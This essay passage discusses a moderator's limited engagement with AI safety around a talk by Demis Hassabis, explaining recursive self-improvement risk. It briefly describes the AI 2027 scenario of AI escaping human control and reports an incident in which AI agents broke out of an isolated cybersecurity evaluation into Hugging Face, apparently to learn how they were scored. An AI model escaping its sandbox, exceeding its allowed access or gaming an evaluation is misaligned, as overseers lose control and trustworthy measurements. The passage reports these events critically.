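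In the 2014 film, a dying scientist's mind is uploaded to a computer and grows so powerful that frightened people set out to destroy it. Mayya mentioned only the self-improvement, which he meant as praise, and he didn't develop the idea. Self-improvement is one of the central ideas in AI safety, and it connects safety to timelines. If an AI system could design experiments, run them with robots and use the results to build a better system, progress could speed up with less and less human labour. People would also have less time to notice that the system's aims had gone wrong.

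The setting only partly explains this. A research institute hosted the event, and the theme was AI's role in scientific progress. A moderator with a Nobel laureate on stage and a hall full of students would naturally ask about drugs and careers, but Mayya also asked about video games, software exports and AGI despite the theme. Hassabis was also unlikely to find the subject strange, since in 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

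The audience came closer to the subject of risk than Mayya did. One person asked why researchers wanted to build an intelligence like ours when it could take away many people's livelihoods and sense of identity. Hassabis said the aim was to understand general intelligence, not to replace humans, and that companies find it more efficient to build one general system than hundreds of specialised ones. Another person asked how to use AI without losing the struggle that brings real understanding. Hassabis said the technology was "sort of neutrally sitting there" and that it was up to each person to use it well. That is reasonable as study advice, but a misaligned system would not be neutral, and a moderator interested in safety could have asked about the phrase. Mayya did not, and the same person then asked Hassabis for advice on how to learn.

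Outside that event, the record examined contains no statement by Mayya on misalignment, extinction risk or AI regulation. It also contains nothing from him on *AI 2027*, the widely read 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and escape human control, on the new models of late 2026, or on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation carried out the break-in, and METR, an independent evaluator, found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The incident closely fits the definition of misalignment and was among the year's biggest AI stories. Mayya's team can turn a news item into a video within minutes, so he may well have covered it on camera.
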